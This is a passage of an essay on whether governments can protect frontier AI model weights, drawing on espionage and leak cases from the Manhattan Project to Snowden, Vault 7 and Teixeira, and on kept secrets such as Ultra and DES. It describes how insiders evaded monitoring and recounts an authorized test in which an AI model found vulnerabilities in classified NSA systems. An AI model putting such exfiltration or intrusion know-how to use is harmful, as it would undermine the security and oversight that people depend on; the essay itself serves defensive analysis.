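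Spies passed about 10,000 pages from the Manhattan Project to Moscow, or roughly 30 megabytes as plain text. A large model might fill two terabytes, more than 60,000 times as much. But a thief with the right access and a portable drive needs to copy the weights only once, whereas Gold, the courier, had to keep meeting his sources for new material, and each meeting gave the FBI a chance to notice.

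Compartments also work differently for model weights. Greenglass knew about lens molds and May about reactors, and neither could have described the whole bomb. Weights are a single object, so a person who can copy all of them gets everything the model can do. A developer can instead split up access so that an insider like Fuchs would need an accomplice. For example, it can require two people to approve any copy or divide the encryption key between them.

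Weights have one advantage over bomb designs, because AI researchers can talk as freely as the Los Alamos scientists did without giving away the weights. At Los Alamos, the secret was the ideas that scientists needed to discuss, so Oppenheimer's weekly meetings inevitably exposed it. AI researchers' algorithmic insights, however, would be about as exposed as the physics was.

A frontier model needs to stay secret for much less time than the bomb design did, because it loses its lead within months or a few years, while a bomb built to the 1945 design would still destroy a city today. The shorter period should make the model easier to protect, but it helps little if a spy is already inside. Soviet intelligence often obtained atomic secrets quickly. A British report concluding that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow within about three months of its completion in 1941, and Fuchs delivered the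 plutonium design less than a year after he arrived at Los Alamos.

Investigators would also have less time to catch someone stealing model weights. They identified Fuchs four years after he had handed over the bomb's design, and Seborer about ten years after he had worked on it. If a model theft went undetected for that long, the model would be obsolete by the time anyone found out, and the thief might have copied each of its successors too.

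## How well have intelligence agencies guarded their own digital secrets?

The atomic spies passed about 10,000 pages to Moscow over several years. The US government estimated that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, copied about 1.5 million documents in less than a year. Four other large losses of digital secrets by American agencies became public over the next ten years. These losses are the closest historical match to a theft of model weights, because cleared staff held valuable files in accredited buildings, mostly on networks cut off from the internet.

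| Case | Access | What got out | Time before the agency knew | How it found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edward Snowden | Contractor and systems administrator, NSA | About 1.5 million documents | 11 months | He disappeared, and newspapers published |
| Harold Martin | Contractor, NSA and other agencies | About 50 terabytes, not all of it classified | Up to 20 years | Reportedly a tip from a Russian company |
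| Shadow Brokers | Unknown | NSA hacking tools | Unknown, perhaps three years | The thieves or their associates posted files |
| Vault 7 | Software developer, CIA | 180 gigabytes to 34 terabytes | About a year | WikiLeaks published |
| Jack Teixeira | Computer technician, Air National Guard | Several hundred pages | 14 months | The files spread online |

### An administrator in Hawaii

Snowden maintained computers at an NSA site in Hawaii, first as a Dell employee. A 2016 review by the House Intelligence Committee describes how he took the files, using methods that needed no advanced skills. In July 2012 he began using two common programs, kept on NSA networks for legitimate work, that download every page on a list. He then used his administrator rights to search colleagues' drives, and persuaded several colleagues to give him their credentials so he could reach files he couldn't otherwise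 access.

The NSA had alarms for unusual traffic, but Snowden's job included moving large numbers of files between servers, so his copying didn't set them off. When a fellow administrator asked why his storage space was unusually full, Snowden said he was downloading software patches. His workstation, like many others at the site, was set up in a way that left a gap in the NSA's monitoring, and he used that gap to get the files off the network. After he moved to a new job in the spring of 2013, he drove 20 minutes back to his old desk after hours to continue copying.

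In May 2013, Edward Snowden told his new employer, Booz Allen Hamilton, that he needed medical leave, and flew to Hong Kong. Booz Allen reported him to the NSA's security office on June 5, the day the first newspaper article based on the files he took appeared.

Edward Snowden's vetting had failed. The CIA, his former employer, updated his entry in the shared clearance database in April 2009, about three weeks after the NSA had checked it, so the NSA missed a warning that later led the CIA to refuse him access. The House Intelligence Committee says that investigators who reviewed his clearance in 2011 never spoke to his CIA supervisors, and that their only character references were his mother and his girlfriend. He passed a polygraph on the second attempt in early 2012, a few months before he began copying files.

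The committee did not interview Snowden or his co-workers, and its account is hostile. The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016) disputes much of it. The committee stated flatly that he never earned a high school equivalency diploma, though a footnote mentions an associate who claimed to have seen records showing that he had. The committee's description of the NSA's networks is more dependable because it rests on the agency's own forensic work. The figure of 1.5 million documents is an official estimate of what he removed, and journalists had published or cited fewer than 1,500 of them by August 2016.

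The committee concluded that fairly simple changes would have stopped or greatly reduced the theft. The NSA could have set an alarm to detect the downloading programs, disabled removable drives for people who didn't need them, and required two people to approve each transfer to a portable device.

### The NSA's hacking tools

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers posted some of the NSA's hacking tools online and offered to auction more. The latest dates on the first files were from 2013, so the theft may have happened up to three years earlier. Nobody has publicly established who the group was or how it got the tools. Reporters have described several possibilities, including that an NSA hacker left tools on an outside server and that an employee took work home to a computer running Russian antivirus software.

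The FBI arrested Harold Martin two weeks after the first release. Martin had worked for several contractors, most recently Booz Allen, and had spent part of that time with the NSA's hacking unit. Over about 20 years he had filled his house, a shed and his car with papers and drives. Politico reported in 2019 that the NSA got his name from the Russian security firm Kaspersky, whose researchers had received odd messages from his Twitter account. Prosecutors never showed that he gave anything to anyone, and the Shadow Brokers continued after his arrest.

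In April 2017 the group released EternalBlue, a tool that exploited a flaw in Windows file sharing to take over a computer without its user doing anything. Microsoft had issued a fix a month earlier, reportedly after a warning from the NSA, but many organizations had not installed it. In May hackers whom the US government later linked to North Korea used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that locked files and demanded a ransom. It hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and forced British hospitals to cancel appointments. In June Russian military hackers released NotPetya, which combined EternalBlue with other methods. They aimed it at Ukraine, but it crippled companies around the world, including the shipping firm Maersk, and the White House estimated the damage at $10 billion.

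A stolen hacking tool stops working on each computer that gets a patch for the flaw it exploits. Patching known flaws doesn't end the threat from a stolen model, because whoever has it can keep using it to look for new ones.

The security firm Symantec found in 2019 that a Chinese group had been using versions of some of the NSA's tools since March 2016, before the Shadow Brokers appeared. Symantec thought the group had most likely captured them during an NSA attack rather than stolen them from the agency. Model developers have an advantage here, because they can let people use a model without sending them its weights, while a spy agency has to put its tools on other people's machines, where the target may copy them.

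### The CIA's Vault 7

On March 7, 2017, WikiLeaks began publishing Vault 7, a collection of files from the CIA unit that builds hacking tools. According to TechTarget, it included nearly 9,000 documents and files, with details of flaws in Windows, iPhones and Android phones. An internal task force called the leak the largest data loss in the agency's history. A jury later convicted Joshua Schulte, a developer who had quarreled with colleagues and managers. Prosecutors said he had secretly kept a way to get administrator access after the CIA revoked his official access.

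The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) found that "day-to-day security practices had become woefully lax" in the unit that built the agency's cyber weapons. Users shared administrator passwords, faced no effective controls on portable drives, and could access old data indefinitely. The unit had not split most of its sensitive tools into compartments. It had put building weapons ahead of securing its own systems and had no plan for limiting the damage if the tools leaked.

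Yet the network had met every CIA requirement, and the agency had certified and accredited it. The requirements didn't include software that records each user's activity, because the CIA had installed it on its main office network but not on the separate systems its units ran for their own missions. Schneier's *Theft of CIA's "Vault Seven" Hacking Tools* describes trial evidence that Schulte put outside disks and thumb drives into his work computer and copied a months-old backup.

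Because of the missing records, the CIA also could not tell whether he had taken 180 gigabytes or nearly 200 times as much. It learned of the theft only because WikiLeaks announced it. The task force wrote that if the thief had worked for a foreign state and published nothing, "we might still be unaware of the loss."

The task force believed, with moderate confidence, that WikiLeaks did not have the finished versions of the tools, which were kept in a better-protected folder. One reason was that the folder was harder to take because it held several terabytes. This is some of the only real evidence that size protects a secret, and the folder was about as big as a large model. But the protection is modest. At 100 megabytes a second, a speed an ordinary portable drive can manage, copying two terabytes takes about five and a half hours. That could deter a thief in a hurry, but it would not have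 deterred Martin, who had 20 years to take material.

### An airman on the night shift

Jack Teixeira was a junior computer technician at an Air National Guard base on Cape Cod. He had a Top Secret clearance and access to JWICS, a network that carries the most sensitive intelligence, because he helped maintain it. Around February 2022 he began posting secrets to an online chat group, at first by typing out passages. By January 2023 he was taking papers home to photograph. The files spread to other sites, and the FBI arrested him in April 2023, when he was 21.

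His colleagues had noticed. The Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) lists four incidents over about six months. In the summer of 2022 someone saw him reading intelligence he didn't need, and in September someone saw him copying it onto a sticky note. His superiors told him to shred the note, but nobody checked what was on it or whether he had shredded it. In October he quoted apparently secret material at a briefing and was ordered to "cease and desist" from his research. In January a colleague caught him reading intelligence again.

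Three people who knew they had to report him to security officials chose not to. Some feared that the officials might "overreact." The inspector general concluded that a proper report could have ended the leak several months earlier. Security officials heard about the January incident, but the account they received greatly understated it.

The unit had also made it easy for him. It encouraged technicians to attend weekly intelligence briefings so they would understand why their work mattered. At night his three-person crew mostly watched the air conditioning and answered phones, sometimes alone for hours. No system tracked what they printed. His background investigation had found some negative information, but the office that granted the clearance did not routinely share such details with an applicant's unit.

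MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members* (2023) reports that the Air Force disciplined 15 people and removed the colonel who commanded the wing. The Air Force also gave the group's intelligence work to other units.

### Why trusted networks go unwatched

Snowden and Teixeira needed access to classified networks to maintain them, but neither needed to read the material on them. The Air Force Inspector General reported that many people in Teixeira's unit thought a clearance and a login entitled them to look at anything they could find. The need-to-know rule was official policy, but the computers didn't enforce it.

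A developer can encrypt model weights so that administrators can move, store and back up the files but can't open them, provided that someone else holds the key. This is easier to arrange for weights, which nobody reads, than for intelligence reports, which thousands of analysts have to read.

Separating these networks from the internet may have made the problem worse. An organization that believes it has kept outsiders out has less reason to watch the people inside. The CIA watched its ordinary office network more closely than the isolated one that held its hacking tools. RAND's upper security levels instead assume that an attacker is already inside. An air gap blocks many remote attacks, but all four identified insiders in these cases had clearances and worked on the protected side.

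Security also came second to other work. The CIA unit was in a hurry to build tools, and the leaders of Teixeira's wing gave security programs too little support. A frontier developer racing its rivals would also be tempted to put security second, whether its owner was a company or the government.

Supporters of state control can fairly argue that these agencies broke or neglected known rules that would have worked if followed. This is probably true of Teixeira, but less true of Vault 7, where the network complied with rules that were too weak. Either way, moving model weights onto a classified network in an accredited building would not by itself ensure that they were carefully monitored.

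### Did the reforms work?

After Chelsea Manning's leak in 2010, President Obama ordered agencies to set up programs to detect insider threats. Edward Snowden started copying classified files nine months after that order.

The NSA responded to Snowden's leaks with 40 reforms called Secure the Net, which its director wanted finished by June 2015. That month the agency told Congress it had completed 34. The Department of Defense Inspector General then checked the seven reforms that mattered most for controlling administrators and published the results in August 2016.

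| Reform | Auditors' finding |
|---|---|
| Create a new system of access levels for administrators | Done |
| Count administrators and remove unneeded powers | Done |
| Require two people for access to data centers | Partly done |
| Require a second proof of identity from administrators | Partly done |
| Monitor what privileged users do | Not effective |
| Reduce the number of privileged users | Not effective |
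| Reduce the number of people allowed to move data on portable devices | Not effective |

The auditors found unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited, including the NSA's data center in Utah. They attributed the problems to the lack of any detailed plan for carrying out the reforms and measuring progress. The auditors picked these seven of the 40 reforms because they carried high risk, so the other 33 may have gone better. But the three that failed would have done the most to catch another Snowden, and the agency had been working on them for three years.

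Other agencies learned little from the NSA's loss. In August 2016 the CIA still did not require users of its systems to give a second proof of identity, such as a physical token, according to the House Intelligence Committee. Schulte had taken the Vault 7 files a few months earlier. Teixeira took secrets from JWICS ten years after Snowden copied files from the same network.

The CIA's task force recommended splitting up hacking tools and the people who work on them, and strictly enforcing need-to-know. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon obtained parts of the task force's report in 2020 and asked the director of national intelligence what had changed, according to his office's *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*. The public still can't tell how many recommendations the CIA carried out. After Teixeira's arrest, the Pentagon ordered its components to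 register every secure room in a central system, appoint officers to keep track of top secret papers and set up an office to oversee the monitoring of users. No public audit shows whether these measures worked.

Keeping records seems to help agencies identify leakers. When Reality Winner mailed an NSA report to a news site in 2017, the agency found from its logs that only six people had printed it. One of them, Winner, had emailed the site from her work computer, and the FBI arrested her within days of learning of the leak. In October 2024 Asif Rahman, a CIA analyst, leaked documents about Israel's plans to strike Iran, and the FBI arrested him less than four weeks later. These investigations were far quicker than the one into Vault 7. But both began when the documents turned up outside the agency, and Rahman had been taking secrets home since the spring. Logs that identify a leaker after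 publication would not have prevented the theft of model weights.

The release of EternalBlue led to a different kind of reform. In November 2017 the White House published the rules by which agencies decide whether to keep a software flaw secret or tell the software's maker. In 2020 the NSA reported a serious Windows flaw to Microsoft and, unusually, took public credit. Reporting flaws reduces the harm from a future theft, because the agency has fewer secret flaws to lose, but it doesn't make the theft less likely.

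### What Mythos found

At a Senate Banking Committee hearing in June 2026, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, argued that developers should have to test powerful models before release. He said that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, and attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and the military's Cyber Command.

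None of the four witnesses listed for the Senate Banking Committee's hearing, *AI and the American Dream* (2026), came from the NSA or Anthropic. Both organizations later declined to comment to the Associated Press. An unnamed American official confirmed to the AP that Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had tested Mythos on highly sensitive government systems. The official said Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this didn't mean it could exploit them in that time (Finley, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*).

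Shashank Joshi, whose article in The Economist made the remark famous, also warned against taking it literally. He wrote that the result surely depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions, and that he should have said so. Straight Arrow News' *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* quotes him and explains that the event was an authorized test in which the NSA reportedly used Mythos to probe its own networks.

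The public doesn't know where the test began. A model can't cross an air gap by itself, so the testers most likely gave it a starting point inside. If so, the test showed how far an intruder or a disloyal employee could get once inside, rather than how easily a foreign hacker could get in. The public also doesn't know which systems the testers included or what Rudd told Warner.

Even the official's milder version is bad news for anyone who wants to rely on classified networks, which contain a lot of old and custom-built software that is hard to replace. AI speeds up the discovery of flaws in that software. IANS's *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026) advises organizations to divide up their networks and improve detection now, since upgrades will take longer. Other attackers may be able to find the same flaws. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and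 executives told the government in a letter that month that Mythos models were good at such work but "not uniquely good", according to Finley.

The NSA deserves some credit for running the test, because an agency that finds its own weaknesses can repair them. Most organizations would be unhappy with the results of a similar test.

### Would companies have done better?

Foreign intelligence services have also attacked private companies, which allows an imperfect comparison. In 2020 Russian hackers broke into the American security firm FireEye and stole the tools it used to test clients' defenses, a loss much like the CIA's. They got in through a tampered update to software from another company, SolarWinds, which also let them into several federal departments. FireEye noticed the breach when someone registered a second phone to an employee's account. Within weeks it had announced the theft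 and published hundreds of ways to detect its tools, the kind of preparation the CIA unit had neglected. It then found the tampered update, which the government had missed for months.

Google also improved its security after Chinese hackers stole some of its intellectual property in 2009. It rebuilt its systems so that being on the office network no longer gave a computer privileged access. In 2017 it began requiring staff to log in with physical security keys, which the CIA had not required in 2016. Google said in 2018 that nobody had used phishing to take over any of its 85,000 employees' work accounts since the change.

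Microsoft did much worse. In 2023 Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior American officials. The State Department noticed after about a month and told the company. A federal review board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. Microsoft could not determine how the hackers had obtained the key. Months later Russian hackers got into the email of Microsoft's own executives through an old test account that did not have two-factor authentication.

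These attacks came from outside, whereas Snowden, Martin, Schulte and Teixeira were insiders. The companies' record against insiders looks no better than the agencies'. Google had strong protection against outsiders, but Linwei Ding copied its documents for about a year, roughly as long as Snowden copied the NSA's.

The comparison with companies is also tilted against the agencies. Leakers often publish government secrets, which makes the loss obvious, while someone who steals from a company usually wants to use the secret quietly. Inspectors general and congressional committees then investigate the agencies and release at least part of what they find. Companies rarely face such investigations, so their worst failures may be unknown.

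Frontier developers have an advantage over the NSA of 2013 because they have far fewer files to protect and almost nobody needs to open them. Anthropic says it requires a second person's approval for access to weights and limits how fast data can leave. The approval rule closely resembles a control that the House committee thought would have hindered Snowden. If those measures work as described, a lone administrator would have a harder time taking the weights than Snowden had taking 1.5 million documents. But the NSA also told Congress that it had finished most of its reforms, and the unlocked racks were found only when auditors walked through its data centers. No frontier developer has published a comparable inspection.

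## Which state secrets stayed secret, and why?

The NSA failed to keep its own hacking tools secret, but it helped keep a code-breaking method out of the open literature for more than a decade. Several other American and British secrets lasted at least that long, though most were kept from only some outsiders.

| Secret | Kept from | How long | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| The F-117 stealth aircraft | The public | Ten years, 1978–1988 | The Pentagon announced it |
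| Differential cryptanalysis | Academic researchers | 14 to 16 years, from 1974 | Academics rediscovered it |
| The idea of public-key cryptography | Academic researchers | Six years, 1970–1976 | Academics rediscovered it |
| Britain's earlier invention of it | The public | 27 years, 1970–1997 | Britain published the papers |
| Ultra, the reading of German ciphers | Germany | Five years, 1940–1945 | The war ended first |
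| Ultra | The public | 34 years, 1940–1974 | A retired officer's memoir |
| Ultra | The Soviet Union | About two years at most | A spy inside the program |

### An aircraft that flew only at night

The F-117 was the first combat aircraft designed around stealth, with a shape and coating that sent little radar energy back to the enemy. The Air Force decided to develop it in December 1978 and first flew it in June 1981, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Black Jet*. The Pentagon did not admit its existence until November 1988, and the public got its first close look in April 1990.

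The Air Force kept the jets, about 55 of them, at the isolated Tonopah Test Range in Nevada. The unit flew them only at night, and its members could not tell anyone what they flew, according to EBSCO. The unit also flew the A-7, an older attack plane. *The Secret Doings at Tonopah*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes the A-7 as a common but puzzling sight in the area.

The secrecy was never complete. The secretary of defense confirmed in 1980 that the United States was working on stealth, and in 1986 a toy company sold a model kit of the rumored fighter. The model looked little like the real aircraft, so the public knew roughly what the Air Force had but not how it worked. No public evidence shows how much Soviet intelligence knew. Lockheed's engineers drew part of the underlying theory from work on how edges scatter waves, which the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev had published openly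 in Moscow in 1962.

Secrecy also made the F-117 less useful. Flying only in the dark exhausted the pilots, and two died in night crashes in 1986 and 1987. The Air Force first used the aircraft in combat over Panama in December 1989, a year after announcing it, so no enemy had a chance to see it in action or recover its wreckage while its existence was secret.

### Two ideas that outsiders found again

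In the early 1970s IBM designed the cipher that the US government adopted in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). By 1974 the designers knew a powerful way to attack such ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994), published 20 years later by one of the designers, explains the method and why IBM had kept quiet about it.

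An attacker gets the target machine to encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. DES mixes each message with bits of a secret key and passes the result through lookup tables. Both messages in a pair get the same key bits, so the key cancels out when the attacker compares them, and the attacker can estimate how the difference will change at each step. If a table turns one difference into another more often than chance would, enough pairs will reveal the key.

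IBM chose the tables in DES so that no difference between two inputs produced the same difference between their outputs more than a quarter of the time. A pattern that must pass through ten such tables therefore succeeds at most about once in a million tries. Breaking DES this way takes about 160 trillion chosen messages, too many to be practical.

Publishing the design rules for the Data Encryption Standard would have revealed a code-breaking method. After talks with the NSA, IBM kept the rules secret to preserve the American lead in code-breaking. Walter Tuchman, who worked on the cipher, later said that the team numbered its documents and locked them in safes because the government considered them classified, according to the encyclopedia article *Data Encryption Standard*.

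The government had published the tables themselves, so anyone could study them. They contained a hidden strength, though many people suspected a deliberate weakness. In 1988 the cryptographer Bert den Boer used part of the idea to attack FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese company NTT. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, and papers by Eli Biham and Adi Shamir soon followed. Nobody has shown publicly whether Soviet codebreakers had also found the method.

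The NSA's 2026 request to Anthropic and OpenAI resembles its arrangement with IBM, but a similar secret would probably not last nearly as long today. Few people outside governments studied ciphers in the 1970s, but in 2026 two companies separately found weaknesses in widely used cryptography. Other companies also have models that could search for such weaknesses.

Public-key cryptography, which protects most traffic on the internet, stayed secret for a shorter time. Anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of the matching private key can read it. James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, worked out in 1970 that this was possible. His colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson found practical methods in 1973 and 1974. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in 1976. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic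 Iconoclast* confirms that they did not know of the British work. Three researchers at MIT announced a version of Cocks's method in 1977.

GCHQ kept its earlier invention of public-key cryptography secret for another two decades. It began releasing a series of six papers in December 1997, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*. The NSA knew by 1986, when it wrote a secret review that cites the British inventors (Burksblog's *NSA Critiques Public Key Cryptography*, 2013). The two allied agencies kept the history secret, although by then the secrecy gave them no technical advantage.

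The secrecy may also have kept Britain from seeing the value of its invention, public-key cryptography. Schneier on Security's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* points out that GCHQ did not think of digital signatures or see that the invention could solve the problem of distributing keys, which are now its main uses. Both needs were obvious to people trying to secure business communications, who had no access to the British papers.

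### Ultra and the wrong adversary

Ultra was the Allied name for intelligence from high-level enemy ciphers, including those of Germany's Enigma machine. British codebreakers at Bletchley Park began reading Enigma messages regularly in 1940, building on methods that Polish mathematicians had given them. German officials investigated possible leaks several times during the war and each time concluded that Enigma was still secure.

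Ultra stayed secret even though about 9,000 people worked at Bletchley Park and its outstations by early 1945. Most of them saw only their own part of the work. Special units took the finished intelligence to a short list of commanders, who could not act on it without a plausible cover story. For example, before attacking a supply convoy found through Ultra, the British would often send a reconnaissance plane so that the convoy's crews would see and report it.

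These rules protected the secret from Germany, but not from the Soviet Union. John Cairncross, whom Soviet intelligence had recruited in the 1930s, worked at Bletchley Park in 1942 and 1943. He took decoded German messages out of the building and gave them to his Soviet contact, including some about German forces before the battle of Kursk. The secret survived partly because the Soviet Union was also fighting Germany and had no reason to reveal it to the Germans.

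A developer whose weights have never appeared online could similarly mistake a thief's silence for good security.

### The submarine engineer who chose the wrong buyer

Jonathan Toebbe, a nuclear engineer for the US Navy, stole reactor secrets for years without anyone noticing, and the FBI caught him only when he tried to sell them.

Toebbe worked on the reactors of Virginia-class submarines. The Navy renewed his Top Secret clearance on March 25, 2020. A week later he mailed a sample of documents to a foreign government and offered to sell more, according to an FBI agent's affidavit (Van Tromp (2021), in *Criminal Complaint*). He later wrote that he had smuggled the files past security checkpoints "a few pages at a time" over several years. He had also taken the training on recognizing insider threats, and avoided showing the warning signs. He offered just over 5,000 sheets for about $5 million.

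The foreign government received the package in April 2020, and the FBI obtained it that December. The affidavit doesn't name the country or explain the delay. A New York Times report carried by the NZ Herald identified the country as Brazil, which has struggled to build a nuclear submarine. A senior Brazilian official said Brazil had cooperated because of its friendly relations with the United States, including those between its intelligence service and the CIA.

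An FBI agent then posed as a Brazilian official. Toebbe suspected a trap and asked for a sign that only the Brazilian government could give, so the FBI arranged a signal in a Brazilian government building in Washington. Toebbe then left memory cards at places the FBI had chosen. The FBI arrested him and his wife Diana, who had kept watch for him, in October 2021. A judge sentenced him to 19 years and 4 months in prison and her to 21 years and 10 months (U.S. Department of Justice's *Maryland Nuclear Engineer and his wife sentenced for Espionage-Related Offenses*).

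As far as is publicly known, no foreign state obtained and used the reactor secrets Toebbe tried to sell. Vetting and checkpoints had both failed, and the secrets stayed safe mainly because Brazil was friendly with the United States and the FBI worked undercover. Toebbe had apparently ruled out Russia and China on moral grounds, though either might simply have paid him.

Companies occasionally benefit from the same kind of warning. In 2006 PepsiCo received an offer of Coca-Cola's secrets and told Coca-Cola, which went to the FBI. The FBI ran a similar undercover operation and arrested a Coca-Cola secretary and two accomplices. A foreign AI company might also warn an American rival, but probably not if it was working with its own government to catch up.

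### One program, two kinds of network

Weapons programs are the closest thing to a controlled test of how well classification protects data. The same companies often keep some of a program's data on classified networks and the rest on ordinary ones, and the same foreign hackers want both.

In the best-known example, hackers whom investigators traced to China began breaking into contractors' networks in late 2006 and took several terabytes of data on the F-35 fighter (The World's *A huge intelligence screw-up turned the government and private companies into cyberwarfare* (2014), an excerpt from a book by the journalist Shane Harris). Plans for the sensors and flight controls appeared to be safe because they were on computers with no internet connection. A Wall Street Journal report, summarized in Fox News' *Official*, likewise said the most sensitive files were offline and out of reach.

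Su Bin, a Chinese aviation businessman, took part in a separate hacking campaign between October 2008 and March 2014. He pleaded guilty and was sentenced to 46 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors' Systems Sentenced*. He worked with two Chinese military officers, one of whom broke into company networks and sent him lists of the files there. Su chose which ones to steal. He cut one 1,467-page list down to 146 files and folders, according to prosecutors (Decker, Donahue and Lewis (2016), *Government's Response to Defendant Su Bin's Position with Respect to Sentencing*). Someone stealing model weights would not need this help, because the weights would be the largest files on the system.

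| Aircraft | Taken from contractors' networks | Classified data |
|---|---|---|
| F-35, from late 2006 | Several terabytes on design and electronics | None taken, according to the Pentagon |
| F-35, Su Bin case | A flight test plan that took nearly 60,000 hours of staff time | None publicly reported |
| F-22, Su Bin case | About 220 megabytes, and training slides on a missile launcher | None publicly reported |
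| C-17 transport, Su Bin case | 65 gigabytes, by the thieves' count | No evidence of any, though the thieves mentioned a "secret network" |

The size of the C-17 theft is uncertain. In a report quoted by The Register (2014), the thieves claimed to have taken 630,000 files, but prosecutors later cited a claim of 85,000. Nextgov's *Chinese man accused of nicking data on C-17 U.S. military cargo plane* (2014) found no evidence that the files included classified information, and prosecutors described the stolen material as export-controlled data and trade secrets. The group took data on 32 American projects in all, according to The Register's *Chinese hacker jailed for shipping aerospace secrets home* (2016).

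In June 2013, Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, told senators he was "reasonably confident" that classified F-35 information was well protected, but "not at all confident" about the unclassified information (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Department of Defense Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2014*, 2013). He said thieves were already taking some of the unclassified data, which would save rivals time and money on their own aircraft. The Pentagon repeated in 2015 that the F-35's classified data was secure (Shalal, *Pentagon says classified data on U.S. F-35 jet fighter program remains secure*, 2015).

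This is real evidence that isolated networks stop many remote attacks. But it comes mostly from the Pentagon, which would have reason to keep quiet about losing classified information. Breaking Defense (2013) qualified Kendall's assurance with "so far, we think." Harris also reports that more than a year later, investigators were still finding breaches they had missed, and that the contractors' computers held highly classified information. When an Air Force investigator asked for a laptop to examine, Lockheed's lawyers supplied a new one that had never been on the company's network.

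The thieves who took the C-17 files wrote in their own report that the data was on a "secret network" that was "normally physically isolated" and could be connected only after project staff had verified their codes (Defense News' *Chinese businessman pleads guilty of spying on F-35 and F-22* (2016)). They may have exaggerated the difficulty to impress the people they reported to, and they may have meant a restricted company network rather than a classified one. If the description is accurate, though, the network was open to hackers whenever staff connected it.

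The comparison also can't separate the effect of the classified marking from that of the network isolation that came with it. A company can disconnect a network without any marking, and the marking alone would not have stopped a hacker. These cases don't test protection against insiders either. Snowden and Schulte both took files from classified networks that remote hackers would have struggled to enter.

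### Why a list of kept secrets misleads

States may still be hiding the secrets they have guarded best, so any count of successes is too low. The public would not know of GCHQ's invention if Britain had chosen not to publish the papers.

An unnoticed theft can also be mistaken for a kept secret. In March 2020 Toebbe, an engineer whose clearance had just been renewed, appeared trustworthy, and his reactor files appeared safe. Cairncross did not confess to British investigators until 1964, about 20 years after he left Bletchley Park. Nobody knows how large either error is, so these cases can't show how often state protection works. They are more useful for showing how people kept particular secrets and what that required.

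### What a frontier developer could copy

Many of these secrets involved few people. Coppersmith names only ten developers of the IBM cipher, and three men did the main British work on public-key cryptography. Ultra involved thousands of workers, but few of them knew the whole story. An AI developer could similarly let only a few people copy its weights. Its algorithmic insights are harder to confine, and outsiders may rediscover them, as they did both cryptographic ideas.

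Ultra's biggest advantage was that it had to stay secret from Germany only until the war ended, and much of the intelligence it produced was useful for just days or weeks. Frontier developers have the same advantage because their models become outdated quickly. The F-117, by contrast, stayed in service for 27 years, and the Air Force kept it secret for only the first part of that time.

Developers could also copy the isolation of Tonopah and of the F-35's offline computers. This would work for training and internal research, but not for a public service. The site would not need to be remote. Tonopah's location mattered because people can see and photograph an aircraft, but they can't learn a model's weights by looking at a building.

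Limiting how a secret is used is harder for a business than for a government. The Air Force kept the F-117 out of combat while it was secret, and British commanders sometimes gave up opportunities to protect Ultra. A developer could similarly limit its use of a model reserved for its own research, but customers expect a commercial model to answer whenever they ask.

IBM came closest to combining secrecy with commercial sales. Customers could use its cipher and read the full design without knowing the reasons behind it. A developer can likewise sell a model's answers while withholding the weights, though rivals can learn from the answers. Lockheed could keep the F-117 secret without losing sales because the Air Force paid for the aircraft and was its only customer. AI developers depend on sales and investors to pay for their next models, so a government that wanted a model kept as secret as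 the F-117 would probably have to pay for it.

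## Does classifying too much weaken protection?

Unlike most classified information, IBM's design rules and GCHQ's invention were small, clearly defined secrets that few people knew. American agencies have reported classifying tens of millions of items a year, many of which probably don't need it. Information is overclassified when the likely harm from its release doesn't justify classifying it, or justifies only a lower level. Critics have argued since the 1950s that overclassification makes important secrets harder to protect. If they are right, a government that classified everything at an AI company might guard the model weights less well than one that classified little besides them.

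### Why officials mark too much

Officials can lose a clearance or a job, or even go to prison, for releasing too much information. Executive Order 13526 also lets agencies punish people who knowingly or negligently overclassify, but agencies hardly ever do.

The 9/11 Commission found that sharing information carried many risks and few rewards within agencies, and that nobody had to bear the long-term consequences of overclassifying. A House subcommittee held a hearing on the problem in August 2004, published as the House Committee on Government Reform's *Too Many Secrets* (2005). Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon security official, testified that she had not found people overclassifying on purpose. She said they were short of time, misunderstood the guidance and feared making a mistake.

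Other officials may have classified information to hide wrongdoing. Steven Aftergood, a secrecy researcher, pointed out that in an army report on Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, the finding that guards punched and kicked detainees was marked Secret. The rules forbid classifying information to conceal violations of law.

Most classification markings are copied from documents that were already classified. Few officials are authorized to classify something for the first time, but nearly anyone with a clearance can quote or summarize a classified document and carry its marking over, which is called derivative classification. The Information Security Oversight Office's *2017 Report to the President* counted 58,501 original decisions that year and about 49 million derivative ones, more than 800 for every original.

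Copying also preserves mistakes. In 1996 investigators for Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan's Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy reviewed about 100 classified documents at the NSA. Nearly every intelligence report among them still carried a marking that the president had abolished more than a year earlier, because the agency had put off updating its computers.

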